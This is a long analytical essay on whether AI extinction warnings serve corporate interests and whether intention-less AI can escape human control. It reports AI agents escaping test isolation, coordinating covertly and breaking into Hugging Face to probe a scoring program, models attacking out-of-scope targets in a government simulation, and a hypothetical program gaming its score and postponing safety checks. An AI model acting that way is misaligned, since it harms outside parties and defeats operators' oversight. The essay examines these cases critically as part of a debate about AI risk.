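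Kokotajlo even risked his own money to give his warning. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. The *New York Times* reported that he was prepared to lose shares worth about 1.7 million dollars, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take shares from former employees for this reason, but he could not have known that when he refused.

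Critics can answer that companies also influence researchers they do not employ. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of papers at two leading machine learning conferences, where the share with authors from large technology companies rose from 13 per cent in 2008/09 to 47 per cent ten years later. The share of new PhDs in AI-related fields at American and Canadian universities who went to industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 70 per cent in 2020. A professor without a company contract may have students, sponsors and former colleagues who depend on one, and may have adopted the industry's idea of what matters.

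This is a sensible reason to look carefully at everyone in the field, including those who say there is no danger. Yann LeCun dismissed the fear of losing control as speculation while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The four authors do not discuss extinction warnings. They connect the push for general-purpose systems with the companies' wish to control as much of the market as possible, which would explain why firms want to build AGI. Bengio, who founded the institute where the four work, wants the firms to stop trying to build it.

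People who warn of extinction can have their own incentives to exaggerate. The Future of Life Institute needs donations, and it would have difficulty raising money to prevent catastrophe if everyone stopped worrying. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Writers sell more books if readers think the danger is great. But these incentives are not the interests of Google or OpenAI. The institute has called for a ban on superintelligence that would end those companies' most ambitious project.

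### OpenAI's pauses and its call for national rules

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped for two weeks the kind of training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After another incident in September, it announced a pause in training its most capable models. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its new GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

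These measures slow a company down in a race and reduce its sales, so a warning meant only as advertising would be unlikely to lead to them. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning and still sold the model, though news that a laboratory has something too dangerous to sell may impress investors.

The pauses show that in 2026 OpenAI's management thought some of the danger was real enough to justify the expense of stopping. They do not prove that Altman was sincere in 2023, because a company whose software has broken into somebody else's computers has ordinary reasons to stop that are unrelated to extinction, such as lawsuits, angry senators and nervous business customers.

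On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. If the company means it, the call follows from the experience of the summer. A laboratory that pauses alone loses ground to the others, so it has a reason to want a rule that binds everybody.

A company seeking only an advantage would also have reasons to call for national rules. They could replace stricter state rules, and OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 to shield AI companies from state laws. Kwon had already favored federal rules in his letter on SB 1047. OpenAI can afford audits that would ruin a small competitor. It also needed to look responsible in front of Congress, and the call carried little risk because President Trump opposed binding guardrails and a strict law was unlikely to pass soon. A sincere company would have made the same statement. The two motives could be distinguished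 by details such as whether OpenAI accepts liability, whether it would leave state laws in force until a national one exists, and how it behaves when a specific bill reaches a committee.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the promises in court, and the Associated Press reported that the firms would "self-police". According to ntv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026), the AI companies reject state regulation despite their apocalyptic warnings.

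The accord is good evidence for part of the interest claim. After years of talk about extinction, the companies got an agreement that lets them supervise themselves and a photograph beside the president. But Meta and Nvidia also signed, and they have done much less to spread extinction warnings, so a company did not need to warn of extinction to get these terms. ntv's summary is also too sweeping, since OpenAI had asked for binding rules three weeks earlier. The accord mostly shows what companies will accept when the president does not want a law. It would be more damaging to the warners if they now used the accord to argue against the next bill.

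### Rainer Mühlhoff and AGI as a political ideology

The discussion so far has assumed that the companies' interests are financial. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician who is professor of the ethics of AI in Osnabrück, thinks this misses the main point. His book *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* came out in July 2025 and has reached far more people than anything in the journals of critical informatics. Mühlhoff reports on his website, in *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*, that the book had spent 50 weeks on the *Spiegel* bestseller list by November 2026, counting an expanded edition, and that it won a prize from the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats. He gave a keynote at the Weizenbaum Institute in November 2025.

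In its announcement, the publisher asks why speculation about salvation or annihilation through AI distracts the public from the harm AI is doing now. This repeats the distraction claim, but Mühlhoff also offers an explanation of where the speculation comes from. apabiz (2026), an antifascist archive in Berlin, quotes his description of the public hype as a "shrill interplay" between fantasies of extinction and salvation. In his account the two belong together because both begin with the idea of an almost magical machine.

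He calls the mistake behind this idea "localism", the belief that intelligence sits inside a single machine or program. But a chatbot's answer depends on data centres in several countries and on thousands of people who have sorted, labelled and corrected its training material. According to Kremers's (2026) summary of the argument in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, once people in the technology elite lose sight of these data centres and workers, they credit the machine with powers of its own, which they welcome or fear depending on their politics.

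Mühlhoff connects these beliefs with a political movement. He names three marks of fascism: hostility to democracy, readiness for violence and the use of technology as an instrument of power. According to Mokre, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, Mühlhoff's core thesis is that Musk, Peter Thiel and the Trump administration are linked by personal ties and by ideologies such as longtermism and transhumanism, the wish to overcome human biology through technology. His main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Musk tried to shrink the American civil service with the help of AI. The government officially closed it in July 2026. To people who believe a superior intelligence is about to arrive, officials, courts and parliamentary debates look like obstacles.

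Evidence that the warnings are sincere weakens the theory that they are marketing, but not this version of the interest claim. Someone can honestly believe that superintelligence is near, lose money because of that belief and still want people like themselves to control the state. The ntv article similarly says that companies refuse regulation partly for profit and partly because some billionaires believe in unconditional progress, whatever the harm to humanity.

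This description fits the people who warn of extinction less well. DOGE justified dismissing civil servants by promising efficiency, without needing any fear of extinction. The ntv headline that calls slowing AI down "murder" echoes a sentence in Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Bengio and the Future of Life Institute oppose unconditional progress. Their 2025 statement made strong public support a condition for developing superintelligence, which is hard to describe as hostile to democracy. Steve Bannon also signed it, so someone can belong to the new right and want to stop AI.

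Philipp Kremers criticises the book from the left, in the German edition of the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He objects that Mühlhoff doesn't define fascism and lists only features that would fit many movements, yet relies on the urgency the word carries because of Hitler and Mussolini. He also thinks Mühlhoff confuses seriously different ideologies, such as cyberlibertarianism, which wants to keep the state out of the internet, and neoreaction, which is openly antidemocratic. In his view, lumping them together makes it impossible to explain the real reasons the technology elite is moving to the right. The same objection applies to the extinction warnings, because Mühlhoff's theory explains Thiel's talk of the Antichrist rather well but hardly explains Hinton's worries.

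### Karen Hao's empires

The American journalist Karen Hao investigated OpenAI for years and published *Empire of AI* in 2025. On 18 May 2026 she opened re:publica, a large conference on digital society in Berlin, where Mühlhoff spoke on the same stage later that day. She said that Silicon Valley and the White House had formed the most powerful alliance since the British Empire and the East India Company, a private company that ruled territory. According to Excélsior's *Karen Hao llama a Europa a liberarse del imperio*, she said that AI firms, like empires, claim resources that do not belong to them, monopolise knowledge and exploit workers, who get very little in return.

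Karen Hao blames an approach she calls "scale at all costs". According to *Karen Hao kritisiert europäischen KI-Kurs*, a report on netzpolitik.org, she thinks these companies know only one recipe: more data, more computing power and more users. She said their carbon emissions have risen by 150 per cent since 2020, when they promised to cut them to zero by 2030. She had spoken to data workers in Kenya and to people who protested against data centres in Chile and Spain.

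In the programme note for *Opening Keynote*, Hao (2026) says that Silicon Valley has presented generative AI and AGI as the key to progress and abundance, and that this narrative "cloaks what's happening beneath the surface". She is criticising a promise, so the keynote supports the claim that extinction warnings serve technology companies only if warnings serve them in the same way as promises. She connects the two in her book, which describes "boomers" and "doomers" at OpenAI. Boomers expected paradise and doomers feared extinction, but both groups took the arrival of AGI for granted, and both could conclude that people like themselves should control it.

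That describes the laboratories well. Outside them, many people who warn of extinction want nobody to build AGI, and a company can't make much use of that conclusion. Hao's evidence about water, electricity and wages also doesn't depend on any theory about the warnings, since a data centre uses the same amount of water whatever its owner says about AI.

She advised Europe to build bicycles instead of rockets, meaning small models for particular tasks instead of huge general-purpose ones. She said we would have a problem if everybody wanted to travel from Munich to Berlin by rocket. Her example of a bicycle was AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. AlphaFold came from Google DeepMind, which also makes huge general-purpose models and whose head, Demis Hassabis, signed the extinction statement.

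### What a motive can and cannot show

Karl von Wendt also prefers AlphaFold, but for a different reason. He wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes novels about AI risks under the name Karl Olsberg. In a March 2024 interview in *TATuP*, the German journal of technology assessment, Reinhard Heil of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology put to him the columnist Sascha Lobo's warning that it suits AI companies to focus on speculative future risks.

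Von Wendt understands why people distrust Musk and Altman. He thinks the two men may be acting out of business calculation or self-importance, since they do everything to bring about the danger they describe. But he points to the more than 200 well-known scientists who signed the statement of May 2023, and finds it arrogant of Lobo to call such people "useful idiots". He would prefer the public debate to focus on the arguments and facts for and against the danger rather than on motives.

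Lobo's phrase is less crude than it sounds, because it implies that the scientists are sincere, which would make them Baptists in Andreessen's sense. Whether they are useful to the companies depends on what they ask for. Von Wendt wants developers to give up general-purpose AI until they understand how to control it, and to put the money into specialised systems. He supports a moratorium because he welcomes anything that slows the race "over the minefield" between Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Under his proposals, these companies would lose their most important projects, and Hao would get many of the specialised systems she calls bicycles.

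A warner's motive affects how strongly the warning counts as evidence, but it cannot settle whether the warning is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some technology is dangerous. An independent expert would warn her in 80 per cent of cases if it was dangerous, and in 10 per cent if it was not. The expert's warning should therefore raise her estimate to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 47 per cent. A company that profits from alarm would warn her in 90 per cent of cases either way, so its warning should leave her estimate at 10 per cent.

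The company's interest makes its warning worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger any smaller, so critics cannot conclude from "Altman profits" that "there is nothing to fear". A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who loses by speaking. If such a person would warn in 30 per cent of cases when the danger was real and in only 1 per cent when it was not, a warning from them puts the probability of danger at about 77 per cent by the same calculation. Kokotajlo's warning therefore deserves more weight than that of his former boss, though he too may be mistaken. The 200 scientists do not count as 200 independent warnings, because they read the same papers and may share an error.

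Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check the facts. Anthropic based its first claims about Mythos on its own tests, and readers who could not repeat them had to ask what the company gained by publishing them. Motives also matter in choosing who writes the rules, since even an honest manufacturer will overlook solutions that would ruin him. Somebody can be right about a danger and self-serving about the remedy. In a 2015 email, Altman went in one line from the worry that nobody can stop AI to the wish that somebody other than Google should build it. Sharing that worry gives a reader no reason to accept Altman as the builder.

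### Is "American" the right word?

Most of the leading laboratories are American, and Hao gives a good reason to care about that. She says that a few AI companies account for much of the American stock market's growth, and that the president's power depends on their success. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Hennig 2026), a newspaper article on Europe's dangerous dependence on the United States, Philipp Hennig wants European policy to aim for technical sovereignty and thinks there is no more time to waste. One can agree with both of them without believing that extinction warnings have anything to do with these problems.

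It is misleading to describe those who warn of extinction as American. Bengio works in Montreal, Hinton is a Briton who made his career in Canada, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The US administration's adviser on AI treated Anthropic's warnings as an attack on American start-ups, which suggests that the government did not see them as serving the national interest.

Focusing on American companies also understates the role of German institutions. Marischka says criticism should not stop at the software company Palantir and the United States, because the German government is pursuing a very similar agenda. In February 2026 the Bundestag approved attack drones from Stark Defence, a start-up in which Thiel has invested, and up to 2.9 billion euros may be spent on them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told parliament in March that Europe regulates AI too much. Marischka argues that the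 more people regard AI as a miracle weapon and a global danger, the more governments that want to be among the leaders feel forced to deregulate it. The German version of the argument for a race does not require any American company, though a few may well profit from it.

German business also has its own interests. Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, has said that Europe needs a "DOGE" too, according to taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Its author, who works in Mühlhoff's research group, sees the real danger in reflexive imitation of Silicon Valley. Dieter Schwarz, the billionaire behind the supermarket chain Lidl, is having an AI park built in Heilbronn. Ministers from Berlin and Düsseldorf joined Microsoft to break ground on a data centre in the Rhineland. Aleph Alpha, the company whose interests German ministers defended in 2023, now belongs to a Canadian firm, according to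 taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Tech-Branche*. Hao doubts that investment in Mistral has made Europe more independent, because Mistral has a partnership with Microsoft.

Switching to a German supplier would not resolve the legal objection to police data analysis in North Rhine-Westphalia. The state's police law allows automated analysis of data with Palantir's software, and the data protection commissioner doubts that the law is constitutional. The interior minister, Herbert Reul, is now interested in alternatives to Palantir. A German program would keep the data and the money away from Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, but the police would still be using it under the same law.

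## Can a system without intentions get out of human control?

Critics who ask which organisation uses a program, and for whose benefit, usually assume that the organisation controls it. The tool claim seems to justify this assumption. If an AI system has no intentions of its own and only carries out what an organisation wants, it is hard to see how it could turn against anyone. The argument has three steps:

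1. AI systems have no intentions.
2. Only something with intentions can get out of human control.
3. So AI systems cannot get out of human control.

Rehak argues at length that AI systems lack intentions. He doesn't state the further premise that a system without intentions can't get out of human control, and he even wants people to monitor how controllable these systems are. But his account of agency gives him a reason to rule out an uncontrollable superintelligence only if he assumes something like that premise. HIIG's *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), the English version of the blog article about the *Spiegel* cover, comes closer to stating it. In it, the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn write that AI systems "have no intentions or interests". In their view, people who take machines for autonomous decision-makers demonise them, while people who understand them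 as tools try to design responsible institutions.

A system can get out of control without intentions, as a forest fire does, so the premise about control is false. People who warn about AI have a more specific fear, that a system will pursue a goal in ways its operators fail to foresee or stop. To pursue a goal, a system only has to choose steps that bring some result closer, and choose different steps when circumstances change. A chess program does this whenever its opponent makes an unexpected move. Rehak grants this much when describing autonomous machines.

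### A program with a badly chosen score

Suppose a company has a program that handles complaints and gives it one point for every complaint it closes. The program can write a proper answer, which takes ten minutes, or send an empty reply, which takes one. Proper answers earn 6 points an hour and empty replies earn 60, so it sends empty replies. Customers then write again, which gives it more complaints to close. The managers look only at the score, so they are pleased with the program.

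Now suppose that technicians stop the program for an hour every night to look for faults, and that the program may postpone this check when it is busy. It earns 23 × 60 = 1,380 points a day with the check and 24 × 60 = 1,440 without it. The program postpones the check every night because that earns more points, although it has no wish to stay switched on and no idea what a technician is.

The program chooses the action *a* with the highest score *S(a)*, but the company cares about *V(a)*, the number of customers helped. *S* and *V* rise together as long as the program can only write proper answers. Once it finds a way to raise *S* without raising *V*, a higher score no longer means that more customers were helped, and a more capable program will find more such ways.

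Swoboda and colleagues describe the same mechanism on the scale that worries people who warn of extinction. It is difficult to specify exactly what an AI system should do. Whatever its final purpose, the system will probably adopt intermediate goals that help with almost any purpose, such as staying in operation. Its abilities might also quickly surpass those of humans, and people would discover only while using it that it was not doing what they meant. The machine would not have to be conscious or dislike anybody for this to happen.

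A critic can reply that the managers of the complaints department caused the trouble, because they chose a bad score, allowed the program to postpone its inspection and did not read the replies. This is true, and the managers can easily correct these mistakes because the program can do so few things that its programmer could list them all on one page. But nobody can write such a list for an AI agent that uses the internet and writes its own software.

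The example also resembles the way developers train language models. The Tübingen linguist and computer scientist Michael Franke explained the method in August 2025 at *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?*, a press briefing arranged by Science Media Center Germany (2025), which puts journalists in touch with researchers. In older AI, researchers write the rules themselves and can look for the faulty one when something goes wrong. In machine learning, they define what counts as good behaviour, usually as a score, and the system finds its own solution. With very large models, he said, something happens and "we don't know why".

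People also do less of the scoring than they used to. At an earlier briefing, Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the AI researcher Marcus Liwicki said OpenAI wanted to automate alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people want. He warned that a system might move away from human values once people no longer took part in the feedback, but thought this was still rather utopian. By August 2025, Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on the ethics of generative AI in Stuttgart, called it the general trend for AI systems to align other AI systems, and said that the models behaved fairly ethically on the whole as a result. But if the scoring model makes a mistake, fewer people can notice it.

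In the most extreme example of a badly chosen goal at the 2023 briefing, somebody asks an AI for a remedy for lung cancer and it starts killing people, because without people there is no lung cancer. Jessica Heesen, who heads a research group on media ethics and the philosophy of technology in Tübingen, called this completely unrealistic science fiction. It is a poor example, since it assumes that the program could kill everybody and that nobody would stop it. Heesen also asked why a superintelligence should be malicious at all. She said that OpenAI had imagined a monster and conveniently supplied the tools to fight it, which she called a great marketing gimmick.

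Later in the same discussion, however, the moderator asked Heesen about safety. She answered that AI systems already have some autonomy, can get out of control, and can contain feedback loops people have not mastered. She thus rejects the idea of an evil machine but accepts that a machine can escape control. She regards this as a matter of product safety, an old subject of engineering ethics and liability law, and cited surgical robots as an example of strict regulation. Her approach works well for a surgical robot, which has one purpose and stays in the operating theatre, but it is harder to apply to a product whose makers do not know everything it can do.

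### What a language model has learned

Rehak argues against machine agency on more grounds than a lack of intentions. He also writes that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, and that they cannot strategically manipulate anyone because this would require a model of the other person's mind. Some of these claims can be tested.

Franke described an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model to predict the next move in chess games recorded only as sequences of moves. When they examined the model, they found that it had learned where the pieces stood and which moves the rules allowed. So it represented its situation, at least in a technical sense. Franke does not think it understood chess as a person does. Someone who knows the game could learn to use a newly invented piece from two or three examples, whereas the model would need almost complete retraining.

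Hagendorff's group trained a language model on false answers, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked about itself, the model described its behaviour as deceptive, although its training had included no such descriptions. Hagendorff called this a kind of situational awareness. Franke was more cautious and said he would always put an asterisk next to such words.

Hagendorff also said that current models easily solve difficult versions of the psychological tests of whether someone can work out what another person believes. Models from about 2020 had failed these tests completely. A program could pass them without having a mind, but if it reliably infers what users feel and want, a company can still use it to manipulate them.

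None of this proves that language models have intentions, especially if intentions require consciousness, but it does count against the claim that they have no internal representation at all. For the question of control, the most important result of Hagendorff's experiment is that the model learned something besides what his group trained it to do. Holger Hoos, a professor of AI in Aachen, said at the same briefing that even the people who train such systems usually do not know exactly what the systems can and cannot do. In 1976, Weizenbaum made a similar complaint about large conventional programs, but their programmers could at least read the rules.

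### Are all AI systems still specialised?

Rehak divides AI into domain-specific systems and AGI, and he wrote in 2023 and again in 2025 that all existing systems are without doubt domain-specific. This is a better reason to be confident that they will stay under human control than their lack of intentions, because a program that can only play chess can't do damage outside the game.

In 2025 Hoos drew a more useful distinction, between AGI and "general purpose" AI. He reserved "AGI" for systems that cover the whole range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence, and thought existing systems were very far from it. But he described language models as a step towards "general purpose" AI, which isn't built for one precisely defined use. A system can therefore fall far short of AGI without being specialised in Rehak's sense.

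Results from 2026 make the older description harder to defend. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025. The estimate for GPT-4, the model in the pause letter, was 3.5 minutes. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its present tasks.

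A horizon of 16 hours means that a model fails half the tasks that would take an expert that long. It does not mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours without trouble. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, and the model had an even chance at each, it would complete the whole project without help in about 3 per cent of attempts (0.5⁵). METR also needs tasks whose results it can check, so its figures are little evidence of how well a model would do a teacher's or a nurse's work. Rehak could fairly say that these systems are strongest in one field, but that field is programming, the most important one for breaking into computers.

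ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests generality more directly. The player enters a small, unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out its rules and goal. People can solve every game in the test. In August 2025 Franke cited its predecessor, in which the player continues a series of pictures, as evidence that GPT-5 was not a step towards AGI. When the foundation released the new test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September.

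The foundation uses Astra's score of 62.7 per cent for fair comparison because it came from standard software that treats all companies' models alike. With software features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The model's performance evidently depends a good deal on the program around it. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and the test does not measure consciousness, common sense or what a model would do without being asked. But a system that works out the rules of unfamiliar games is even harder to call domain-specific than the chatbots of 2023 were.

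Scepticism about particular abilities has also become outdated quickly. Hoos said in 2025 that GPT-5 was very bad at logical reasoning compared with people, and he saw no way for language models to become good at it just through greater size or small improvements. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI declared the hardest part of its FrontierMath collection of mathematical problems saturated, after Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on it. But Hoos was also talking about other abilities, such as planning and proving that software is correct, and Astra may be more than a larger version of GPT-5. So far, Hagendorff has judged the direction better than Hoos. He warned at the briefing against giving in to the general disappointment about GPT-5, because the trend over several years was clear and the future "completely open".

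### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could attack computer systems, and some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and published its report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account. According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

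This can be read as evidence that AI agents pursue goals nobody planned. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, not to attack another company. Like the complaints program, the agents had a score to raise and found a way towards a higher one that the people in charge had not considered. They chose steps that would have revealed how the scoring worked, and loss of control requires no more than that. This description avoids METR's language about what motivated the agents, which may sound like the anthropomorphism that the critics dislike. OpenAI failed to foresee the attack or to stop it while it was going on.

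The incident can also be read as a failure by the firm that ran the test. OpenAI had set the agents the task of breaking into computers, so it is hardly surprising that they did. The company built the isolation that failed, and it discovered only a week after the attack ended that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's experience supports this reading. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, which it said had been misconfigured. If so, the way the companies ran their tests can explain the breaches without attributing intentions to the systems.

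Kettemann and Efferenn's article and Rehak's evidence to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia both date from March, so neither deals with these events, but the second interpretation follows easily from both. Rehak would presumably ask who set up the test and why a company may run such tests on its own authority. Kettemann and Efferenn write that the best automated systems are "humble", meaning they recognise when they should stop and consult a person, which is the opposite of how OpenAI's agents behaved.

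Tests without a fault in the environment can help to distinguish the two explanations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes one by the British AI Security Institute. In a complete simulation, an early version of Astra carried out attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, but a faulty test environment cannot explain the result.

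Both explanations can be true. A company loses control of an agent when the agent does something unplanned and the company's precautions fail, so an investigator who finds one of these causes should still look for the other. The agents may still have done something remarkable even though OpenAI was careless, and the incident doesn't prove that no precautions could have worked.

### The hidden assumptions in extinction arguments

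Bareis and colleagues' review of academic papers was part of a larger project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, described in ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. From 2024 to 2025, the team examined whether AI could escape control and so endanger humanity's existence. They also planned interviews about the situation in Germany and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. They noted that there were no consistent methods for assessing such risks.

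For the review, the three researchers narrowed 233 search results to 81 papers, and at least two researchers read each paper. They wanted to identify the unstated assumptions behind claims that AI might go out of control.

Many papers treat intelligence as a contest between people and machines, starting from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, or from famous victories in games. If somebody thinks of AI as a rival from the start, it seems natural that it will one day want to win. Other papers link loss of control to an awakening. One predicts that AI will develop motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another divides history into the time before and after machines acquire self-consciousness. Bareis and colleagues object that nobody can observe such inner states from outside. They also criticize the papers for not discussing the conditions that any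 such future would depend on, such as infrastructure, politics and the power of large companies.

These are good objections to the papers, but they also raise a problem for the tool claim. An author who expects machines to escape when they become conscious assumes that control depends on consciousness, and so does a critic who expects them to stay under control because they are not conscious. The complaints program shows that this assumption is wrong. An extinction argument that doesn't rely on it is less dramatic and harder to dismiss as science fiction.

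Bareis and colleagues also argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. This is true of the whole story, including the end of humanity, but parts of it can be tested, as the British simulation shows. Researchers can measure how often an agent exceeds its instructions, whether it evades monitoring and how long its operators take to notice. The advice from Bareis and colleagues to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how organisations actually use AI would suit an investigation of the July break-in well.

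### Responsibility for a system that surprises its makers

The tool claim holds up only on responsibility. Kettemann and Efferenn concede that some systems develop patterns even their developers cannot fully explain, but they insist that "responsibility shifts, but does not disappear". OpenAI decided to build the agents, test them on attacks and connect them to machines from which they could reach the outside world, so it remains responsible for what followed even if nobody there could have predicted the particular attack.

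A company that uses a system it knows to be unpredictable takes a known risk, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. Hoos said publicly a year before the break-in that developers do not know exactly what their systems can do, and after the reports of August 2026, no laboratory can claim to be surprised that agents may leave a test. Critics can therefore hold such a company to account, like the owner of a dog known to be hard to control, without calling its AI a tool.

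Responsibility cannot replace control, however. A court can make a company pay after the damage, but someone has to prevent damage that no company could pay for. Kettemann and Efferenn put their hopes in well-designed cooperation between people and machines, with the right people in the right positions. Their main example is a bank employee who examines the computer's recommendation before a customer gets a loan. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An employee who spent one minute on each would need about 29 weeks at 40 hours a week to read them all. Supervision at that scale requires other programs, which also need supervision.

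At the 2025 briefing, a journalist's question raised the issue of whether governments should organise safety tests. Hagendorff thought it best for people without conflicts of interest to run them, but saw no need for the state to take over because the dangers were probably not yet great enough. He added that this might change.

### From a break-in to extinction

The July incident, in which agents got into computers, was a loss of control by any reasonable definition, but it was very far from the end of humanity. To threaten everyone's life, a system would have to keep running after its operators had tried to stop it, with computing power and money of its own. It would also need some means of killing or governing people, and it would have to withstand everything governments, armies and engineers around the world could do to stop it. Nobody has observed a system that could do all this. Better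 programming ability makes some of these steps easier, but it doesn't make the whole sequence likely.

Supporters of the warnings acknowledge part of this. In its chapter on "rogue AIs", meaning systems that pursue goals against people's interests, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the technical mechanisms as more speculative than the other dangers it covers, such as malicious use. It also argues that a loss of control could be catastrophic without being violent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human power. Showing that AI could cause the last of these does not show that it could kill everyone.

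Probability estimates do not help much here. *Der Spiegel* quoted Dario Amodei as putting the probability that AI will destroy humanity at 25 per cent and Geoffrey Hinton as putting it at 10 to 20 per cent. Kettemann and Efferenn object that neither figure can be checked scientifically. Bareis and colleagues explain that this is a serious problem because experts usually calculate a risk by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. With eight billion lives at stake, the result depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody knows. A probability of 10 per cent gives an expected loss of 800 million lives, and one in a million gives 8,000.

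Hoos and Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, debated in 2023 how to respond to this situation. Both thought that AGI was a long way off, and Kersting did not expect to see it in his lifetime. Hoos nevertheless wanted to ban research that aims at AGI, as Germany bans human cloning, mainly because he thought society was not prepared for it. He expected extreme inequality if one person owned machines that could do every job. He also saw no technical reason for development to stop at the human level. If it continued, he would worry a great deal about losing control, since an intelligent system can get around many safeguards. He said people should not wait to take asteroids seriously until astronomers have discovered one three years from impact.

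Kersting replied that nobody discusses asteroids as if they were as important as climate change. He complained that people had been discussing a possible AGI that way since the open letters, and he feared this was becoming a smokescreen. He also told the journalists that he had invested in the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha. Hoos agreed that AGI must not dominate public debate and that the damage people can do with existing AI was much more urgent. He still thought it wise for some researchers to study the risks of AGI, just as some astrophysicists study asteroids. The two therefore disagreed about how much attention AGI deserved, but hardly at all about whether machines have intentions.

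A catastrophe might also develop gradually, not only as the single blow that the comparison with asteroids suggests. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a powerful system with an "accumulative" path, on which smaller harms slowly weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Several of the present dangers Rehak lists, such as dependence on a few suppliers, surveillance and mass-produced fraud, could contribute to such a path. No machine would need a plan for this to happen, and most of the organisations involved would be using their systems as they intended.
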